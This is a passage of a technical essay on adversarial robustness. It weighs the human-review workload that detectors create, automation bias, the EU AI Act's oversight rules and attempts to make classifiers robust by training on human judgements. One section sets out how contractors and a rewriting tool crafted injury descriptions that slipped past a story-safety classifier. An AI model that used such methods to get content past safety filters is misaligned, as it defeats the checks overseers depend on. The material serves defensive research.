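The experts in these image tests were either other neural networks or simulations, not people. One simulated expert, for example, is right 94% of the time on certain classes. The CIFAR-100 test assumes that the perturbation does not affect the experts' answers. For people, that is reasonable if the perturbation is faint, but less reasonable if the attacker uses a robust network to compute a larger one. The researchers also designed the attacks themselves, and given the history of evasion defences, it seems wise to wait for other groups to try their own attacks.

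### How much work does review create?

A detector can send reviewers the confident adversarial examples that deferral misses, but it also sends them many harmless inputs. Suppose a service receives one million inputs a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 inputs.

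Only about one in 106 of these cases is hostile. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 84 hours a day, so the service needs eleven reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would see 960 cases in a shift, about nine of them hostile.

| Hostile inputs caught | Harmless inputs wrongly flagged | Cases to review | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 84 |
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 84 |
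| 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 9 |
| 20% | 1% | 10,019 | 83 |

The workload depends almost entirely on false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% saves 75 hours a day, while catching more attacks adds almost no work. The last row shows what might happen if attackers adapted to the detector. The number of cases would fall by less than 1%, so the reviewers would be about as busy as before and might not realise that most attacks were going undetected.

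Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose the reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, as in the deferral example, and the classifier gets 1% of the flagged harmless inputs wrong. On those 9,999 inputs, the reviewers make about 500 mistakes where the classifier would make about 100, an increase of 400. Each review also counts as 0.02 of a mistake, which adds the equivalent of another 202. Review therefore adds the equivalent of about 602 ordinary mistakes and stops about 90 of the 95 attacks, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least seven times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

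The detector's main contribution is to make human review worthwhile. Without it, the service would have to review the whole million to find the same attacks, and review would make sense only if an attack did about 630 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

The same numbers limit what a detector can learn from an analyst's occasional labels. If the analyst labels 100 flagged cases chosen at random, only about one will be an attack. Collecting 50 labelled attacks this way would take around 44 hours. The analyst would do better to label the cases with the highest alarm scores, but the detector would then learn little about attacks that it scores low.

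### When reviewers trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Experiments in medicine and other fields have found that wrong advice from a machine can lead people to make mistakes they would not have made alone. Researchers know much less about what happens when someone is attacking the machine. McCoppin and colleagues cite a 2022 report that found little research on users' trust in a system after an attack.

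A reviewer who reads the label "dog" and only glances at the picture may not notice that it shows a cat. If reviewers accepted the classifier's answer in 30% of cases without really looking, and judged the rest as accurately as before, they would stop about 63 of the 95 flagged attacks instead of 90.

Measuring reviewers by overall accuracy would not reveal that they were agreeing with the classifier every time, and might even encourage it. The classifier correctly classifies 99% of the flagged harmless inputs, which make up nearly the whole queue. A reviewer who always agreed with it would be right in 98% of cases and stop no attacks. A careful reviewer with a 5% error rate would stop nearly all the flagged attacks but score only 95%, and so rank lower. A better method is to mix known attacks into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches.

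One remedy is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the classifier's. The system can then compare the two and send disagreements to a second person. This keeps the reviewer's judgement independent, which is the main reason for having a reviewer. But naming what a picture shows takes longer than approving a label, and reviewers lose the classifier's help when it would have been useful. A service could reduce both problems by hiding the label only when the detector flags a possible attack, and showing it when the classifier is merely unsure.

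Hiding the classifier's label from the reviewer would not help if the image itself is misleading, as a tampered mammogram can be. Attackers can also target the reviewers themselves, so designers should not assume that human judgement is safe from attack.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in employment, education and law enforcement. Two of its articles address human review and resistance to attack.

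Article 14, as published in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

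Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. Bastounis and colleagues contrast the duty to resist attacks with experimental evidence suggesting that such resilience is hard to achieve.

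Neither duty applies yet. The general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems that July, in a regulation printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those in employment and education.
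- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for showing that a classifier resists attack.

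Article 14 also does not specify which cases a person should review. A provider could build a clear screen, an override button and a warning about automation bias, but send reviewers only low-confidence cases. Reviewers would then have every power the article describes, but would never see an adversarial example that the classifier labels with high confidence.

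## Does learning from human judgements make a classifier more robust?

People usually give an attacked photograph its original label, at least when the perturbation is faint and the attacker computed it on an ordinary network. The main argument for training on human behaviour is that a classifier that relied on the same information as people should also be unaffected by such changes.

Researchers have tried several kinds of human signal: the spread of labels people give, the parts of a picture they rely on, their judgements of similarity, recordings of brain activity, and attacks people write. For image classifiers, no human signal has yet produced a large gain against a strong attack without adversarial training. Human-written attacks have helped text classifiers more, but the main benefit is that new attacks take longer to find.

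The argument also has a gap, because a network trained on people's responses to ordinary photographs can match people on every one of them and still change its answer when a photograph is altered slightly. Adversarial examples are altered images of this kind, and nobody has labelled them. Adversarial training uses such images directly, whereas human responses to the original photographs affect how the network classifies the altered ones only if what it learns from the originals carries over.

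### Learning from disagreement between labellers

An ordinary label records one class per image, even if people disagreed about it. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, kept the disagreement. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image, and called the result CIFAR-10H. The training loss is still cross-entropy, but it now covers every class that people chose:

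loss = −Σ p(c) · ln q(c), summed over all classes c.

Here p(c) is the share of people who chose class c, and q(c) is the probability the network gives it. Suppose 30 of 51 people call a blurred picture a cat and 21 call it a dog. A network that puts 99% on "cat" and 1% on "dog" has a loss of

−(30/51) · ln 0.99 − (21/51) · ln 0.01 ≈ 1.90.

A network that gives the same 59% and 41% as the people has a loss of about 0.68, the lowest possible for this picture. If the picture had only the single label "cat", the confident network would have the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.53. Training on human labels therefore teaches the network which pictures are ambiguous and which classes look alike.

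Peterson and colleagues tested the robustness of networks of eight designs that they had already trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each one further on 9,000 of the relabelled images, using either the human labels or the usual ones, then attacked it with a budget of 4, presumably out of 255 brightness steps. The table averages the results over the eight designs.

| Measure under attack | Usual labels | Human labels |
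|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one gradient-sign step | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Cross-entropy, one gradient-sign step | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy, projected gradient descent | 0% | 1% |

Under the one-step attack, human labels raised accuracy for five network designs, lowered it for two and left one unchanged. The loss halved, but loss can fall without the network making fewer errors. If the network gives an attacked image of a cat a 0.1% probability of being a cat, the loss is 6.9. If it gives 10%, the loss is 2.3. The network is probably wrong in both cases, but less confident in the second.

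Peterson and colleagues point out that the repeated attack raised the loss more slowly after training on human labels, and they conclude that the attacker has to work much harder. But an attacker needs only a wrong answer, whatever the loss, and the attack still produced one on 99% of the images. Peterson and colleagues had expected some protection partly because defensive distillation also trains on softened labels, but Carlini and Wagner had already broken that defence.

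Human labels did help on ordinary inputs. In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of animal and vehicle, networks trained on human labels scored 51.4%, compared with 49.4% for networks trained on the usual labels. The networks trained on human labels were also much less confident when they were wrong, which could help a system flag its ordinary mistakes for a reviewer.

Cost is a further obstacle. Each worker earned $1.50 for 200 judgements, so the labels cost about 39 cents per image, and labelling a million images at that rate would cost about $390,000. Peterson and colleagues suggest collecting extra labels only for images that people are likely to disagree about, since about 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

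More recent work uses soft labels in adversarial training, because a network can otherwise memorise its labels and do worse on new attacked images. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) cites evidence that human labelling errors create less adversarial risk than errors spread evenly over all classes, so its method tries to imitate how human labellers spread their answers. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also softens labels during adversarial training, and reports that this is especially effective against AutoAttack. In both methods, however, the network generates the soft labels, so the results support soft labels in general but do not show that people supply better ones.

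### Learning which parts of a picture matter

People tend to recognise an animal by its face and a car by its wheels and front. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data on which parts people rely on, collected through an online game called ClickMe. A player selects the important parts of a picture, and a network tries to name the object from those parts alone. Averaging the selections gives a map of how important each area is. The data cover 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

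Ordinary networks match these maps poorly. Among 84 networks, the closest match reached only 38% of the agreement between groups of people, and one of the most accurate classifiers reached 22%. Half of the networks did no better than a single average map, which favours the middle of the picture.

To improve the match, Fel and colleagues added a term to the training loss and called the method the neural harmonizer. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

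L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σᵢ ‖Pᵢ(g) − Pᵢ(h)‖.

Here h is the human map and g is the network's map, which is computed from the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel. Pᵢ gives a map at the i-th of several levels of blur, and λ weights the comparison. The method puts both maps on the same scale and compares only the areas that score above average. If people mark a monkey's face but the network responds most to the leaves behind it, the loss is high, and training shifts its response towards the face.

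In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether training with the harmonizer makes networks more robust. For each of 1,000 pictures, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that altered the network's answer. The average change was 14.69 for a ResNet-50 trained with the harmonizer and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ordinary images. Human maps seemed to provide a good part of the benefit of adversarial training without its usual loss of accuracy.

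The attack was too weak to show this. It took only three gradient steps, and a short search tends to overestimate how large a perturbation an attacker needs. Another reason to doubt the figures is that the most accurate ordinary network in the study scored about as well on this measure as the adversarially trained ones. The search could also enlarge the perturbation until the answer changed, and it succeeded on every picture, so the study gives no robust accuracy for a fixed limit on perturbation size.

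The harmonizer also changes the gradients that the attack follows, so it could make adversarial examples harder to find without moving the decision boundaries. Testing with an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack, would help rule this out.

Linsley and colleagues also found that successful perturbations of harmonized networks fell mostly on parts of the image that people find important, such as the monkey's face. They count this as a form of robustness, because people can see such changes more easily and should be affected by them as well. This is a mixed benefit for a system with human reviewers, because reviewers cannot correct an error when the perturbation misleads them too.

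Redgrave and Czajka used human maps for a different purpose, to reduce the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. Their method keeps some fragile but useful features if they lie in the areas the map marks as important. In photographs of birds, people marked only the bird, while automatic maps sometimes included a nearby feeder. Compared with similar methods, theirs gave higher clean accuracy and about the same robust accuracy. It also worked with automatic maps, so it does not require human ones.

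### Similarity judgements and brain recordings

People can also judge which pictures look alike, and a network can learn to represent those pictures in similar ways. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who found that models with representations closer to people's coped better with unfamiliar data. The same models did better on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. None of these tests uses perturbations computed against the model, so this evidence for the approach has little bearing on evasion attacks.

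Brain recordings might capture information that people cannot put into words. Early studies trained networks to match activity in the visual cortex of mice or monkeys and reported modest gains in robustness. These recordings require electrodes or other invasive methods, and the researchers often used small sets of simple images.

Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness*, used brain recordings from ten people who had viewed 16,540 pictures from 1,654 classes. The recordings came from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers trained networks based on ResNet-50 both to classify each picture and to predict the EEG signal at 17 electrodes over the second around the picture's appearance. The loss for the EEG task was the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded signals,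 and training also adjusted the balance between the two tasks.

They trained 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 designs, ten people's recordings and three random starting points. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. Networks that predicted the EEG better also gained more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. The link was strongest for brain activity about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared.

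The gains were small, and some did not depend on what the brain recordings contained. Networks also became more robust when they trained on shuffled EEG or random numbers, although real EEG helped most. Learning any second task may discourage a network from relying on fragile patterns. The correlation is also inconclusive, because certain network designs did well at both tasks, and the design itself could be the cause.

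Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2021) recommend controls like these in *Bio-inspired Robustness*, a review of defences that imitate features of human vision. They found that many evaluations of these defences were inconclusive. They advise designers to disable the new component or replace it with a simpler one, and to check that it does not merely mask gradients.

Their concern about masking proved justified for VOneNets, a family of networks whose first stage imitates an early part of the visual cortex. Hoak and colleagues had to drop all seven from their study because altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack from running. They suggest that earlier tests may have overstated how robust these networks are.

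Copying the brain more closely may also protect classifiers less than people expect. Linsley and colleagues cite evidence that neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain tolerate perturbations about as well as adversarially trained networks do. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests the same. If individual neurons are that easy to disturb, people's stable judgements must depend on more than the activity of single cells.

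### Attacks written by people

Adversarial training can also use people instead of a gradient search to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This suits text, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning and no simple norm measures how noticeable a change is to a reader.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, studied a classifier that screens the next sentence of a story and should block any sentence in which a character gets hurt. They improved it in three rounds:

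1. Paid contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept 12,514 versions that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. This gave another 4,904 examples.

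After each round, people labelled the new examples and the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

The contractors then attacked the finished classifier, so the test was adaptive. The average time to find a successful attack rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. One person with the tool could find about 18 attacks in an eight-hour day, down from 37. The extra training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary passages. Every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, but this required a strict threshold that also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages.

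The remaining mistakes tended to be less blatant. One passage that fooled the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while one that fooled the final version only implied that a character's father had died. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves, they got more direct injuries past the classifier than the contractors had. The contractors' results therefore understate what a skilled attacker could do.

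Collecting thousands of human attacks is expensive, so *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) trains a generator to imitate them. One test used ANLI, a dataset in which people wrote examples over several rounds to fool models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training on imitated attacks improved robustness to later rounds of human attacks by 11%, and the generator still helped when trained on only 1,000 real examples. Training on standard automatic attacks, such as TextFooler, did not improve robustness to later human attacks.

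The generators that fooled the classifier most often were not the most useful for training. A generator can have a high success rate because it repeats one trick that people would never use. A defender who expects human attackers therefore benefits more from examples of what those attackers try than from a larger number of automatic attacks. Attacks that analysts label in a running system could supply such examples.

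These results do not carry over directly to images. A person can invent a misleading sentence, but cannot work out by hand how to adjust thousands of pixels by a few brightness steps each. Human-designed attacks on images would mostly be visible, such as stickers, crops and inverted colours, which certificates and norm-based training often do not cover.

### The experiment that is still missing

The text results held up against an adaptive attack only in that attackers needed about twice as long. The image results either failed against an adaptive attack or have not been tested against one. Human labels gave almost no protection against repeated gradient steps, importance maps have been tested only against a short search, and part of the gain from EEG remained when the recordings were meaningless.

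A fairer test of human labels would combine them with adversarial training. Researchers could train three otherwise identical networks on attacked images, one with the usual labels, one with soft labels from a network and one with soft labels from people, then test each with AutoAttack and with attacks adapted to it. If the third network did best, the improvement could be attributed to the people's judgements. The second network is needed for comparison because any soft labels might help.

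### Human-like networks are not always robust

If human-like vision makes networks robust, networks that resemble people more closely should withstand attacks better. Hoak and colleagues tested this on 118 existing networks. They took the networks' scores on 106 benchmarks that either compare networks with brain recordings or human behaviour, or measure performance on difficult images. They then attacked the networks using AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, small enough that many ordinary networks would still classify some images correctly.

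On average, similarity to brain recordings or human behaviour only weakly predicted robustness. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no statistically significant link at the larger ones, where many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

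The best predictors were texture benchmarks, including tests of whether a network classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. A defender can encourage a network to rely on shape without any human data. In *HAD-GAN*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) repainted training pictures in the styles of many paintings, so that shape became a more reliable clue than texture. They reported better results than adversarial training on three small datasets, but their tests predate AutoAttack and need repeating with stronger attacks.

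Studies of the reverse question, whether more robust networks match brain activity better, have produced conflicting results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and found that they matched the recordings slightly less well than ordinary networks did. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports the opposite for people. Researchers who try to identify what someone saw from a brain scan often translate the scan into CLIP's internal representation, and this worked better with an adversarially robust version of CLIP. The two studies differ in species, recording method and measure of similarity, so both findings may be correct.

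### Robust networks do not always classify as people do

The strongest evidence that robustness does not make a network human-like comes from Reznik and colleagues. They searched for pictures that four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers would label differently. The classifiers scored between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

For each picture, they chose two classifiers and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other. An image generator produced candidate pictures, and a search program adjusted the generator's inputs to minimise

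−ln f₁(A | x) − ln f₂(B | x).

The first term is low when the first classifier confidently assigns picture x to class A, and the second is low when the other classifier confidently assigns x to class B. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it. It produced three pictures for each combination of the six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, or 1,008 pictures in total.

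Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with no time limit, and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each picture. The table shows how often different predictions matched an individual person's choice. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Prediction | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
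| The majority of the other people, on the same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four, on pictures made to divide two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, average over all pictures | 67.3% |
| One other person, average over all pictures | 81.3% |

The four scores in the first row had to average 50%, but one classifier could still have scored far above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the real data, none of the four was clearly closer to people's choices than the others.

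Ambiguity in the pictures does not explain the result. Even when all ten people agreed, the four classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a person said they were certain, the classifiers matched that person's choice 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched it at least 92.6% of the time.

The researchers selected these pictures for disagreement, so the pictures exaggerate how often the classifiers would disagree with people in ordinary use. Among the 17 classifiers not used to make the pictures, those with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more closely with people.

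Some of the generated pictures were further from natural photographs than the small distance that adversarial training covers. Beyond that distance, the training gives no direct guidance about where the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" should lie.

The study shows that robustness alone does not make a network categorise as people do. It does not show that training on human behaviour would fail, because none of the 21 classifiers had been trained that way. Conversely, the CIFAR-10H networks spread their answers much as people do, but a standard attack fooled them almost every time.

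Bartoldson and colleagues argue that making networks more human-like will not solve adversarial robustness, because people also misclassify many of the images that fool the best networks. Human accuracy therefore limits what imitation can achieve, but a network that matched people on attacked images would still be a large improvement on the best current ones.

Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what pictures of each class look like, instead of learning only how to tell the classes apart. Such a model has some basis for judging a picture very different from its training photographs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, earlier classifiers of this kind predicted people's choices better than ordinary ones, but researchers have yet to test whether such classifiers would also draw more human-like boundaries between ImageNet classes.
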